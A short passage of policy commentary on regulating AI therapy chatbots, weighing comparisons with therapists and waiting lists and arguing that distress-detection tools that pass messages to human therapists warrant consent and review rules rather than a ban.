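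Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a chatbot with. The Irish bodies compare it with a therapist, while Canadian patients on a waiting list may have to compare it with no help at all. Neither comparison is enough to establish whether a particular chatbot is safe. A harmful chatbot can be worse than no help, and researchers could test for this in a trial that compares its users with people on a waiting list.

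The arguments for banning AI therapy are also much weaker when the software only detects distress and passes the message to a person, because it does not replace the therapist and the message might otherwise go unread. Risks remain, such as false labels in a patient's record or a therapist who stops reading messages the software does not flag. Illinois could address these without banning detection by requiring consent and professional review, as it already does for some other uses of AI in therapy.
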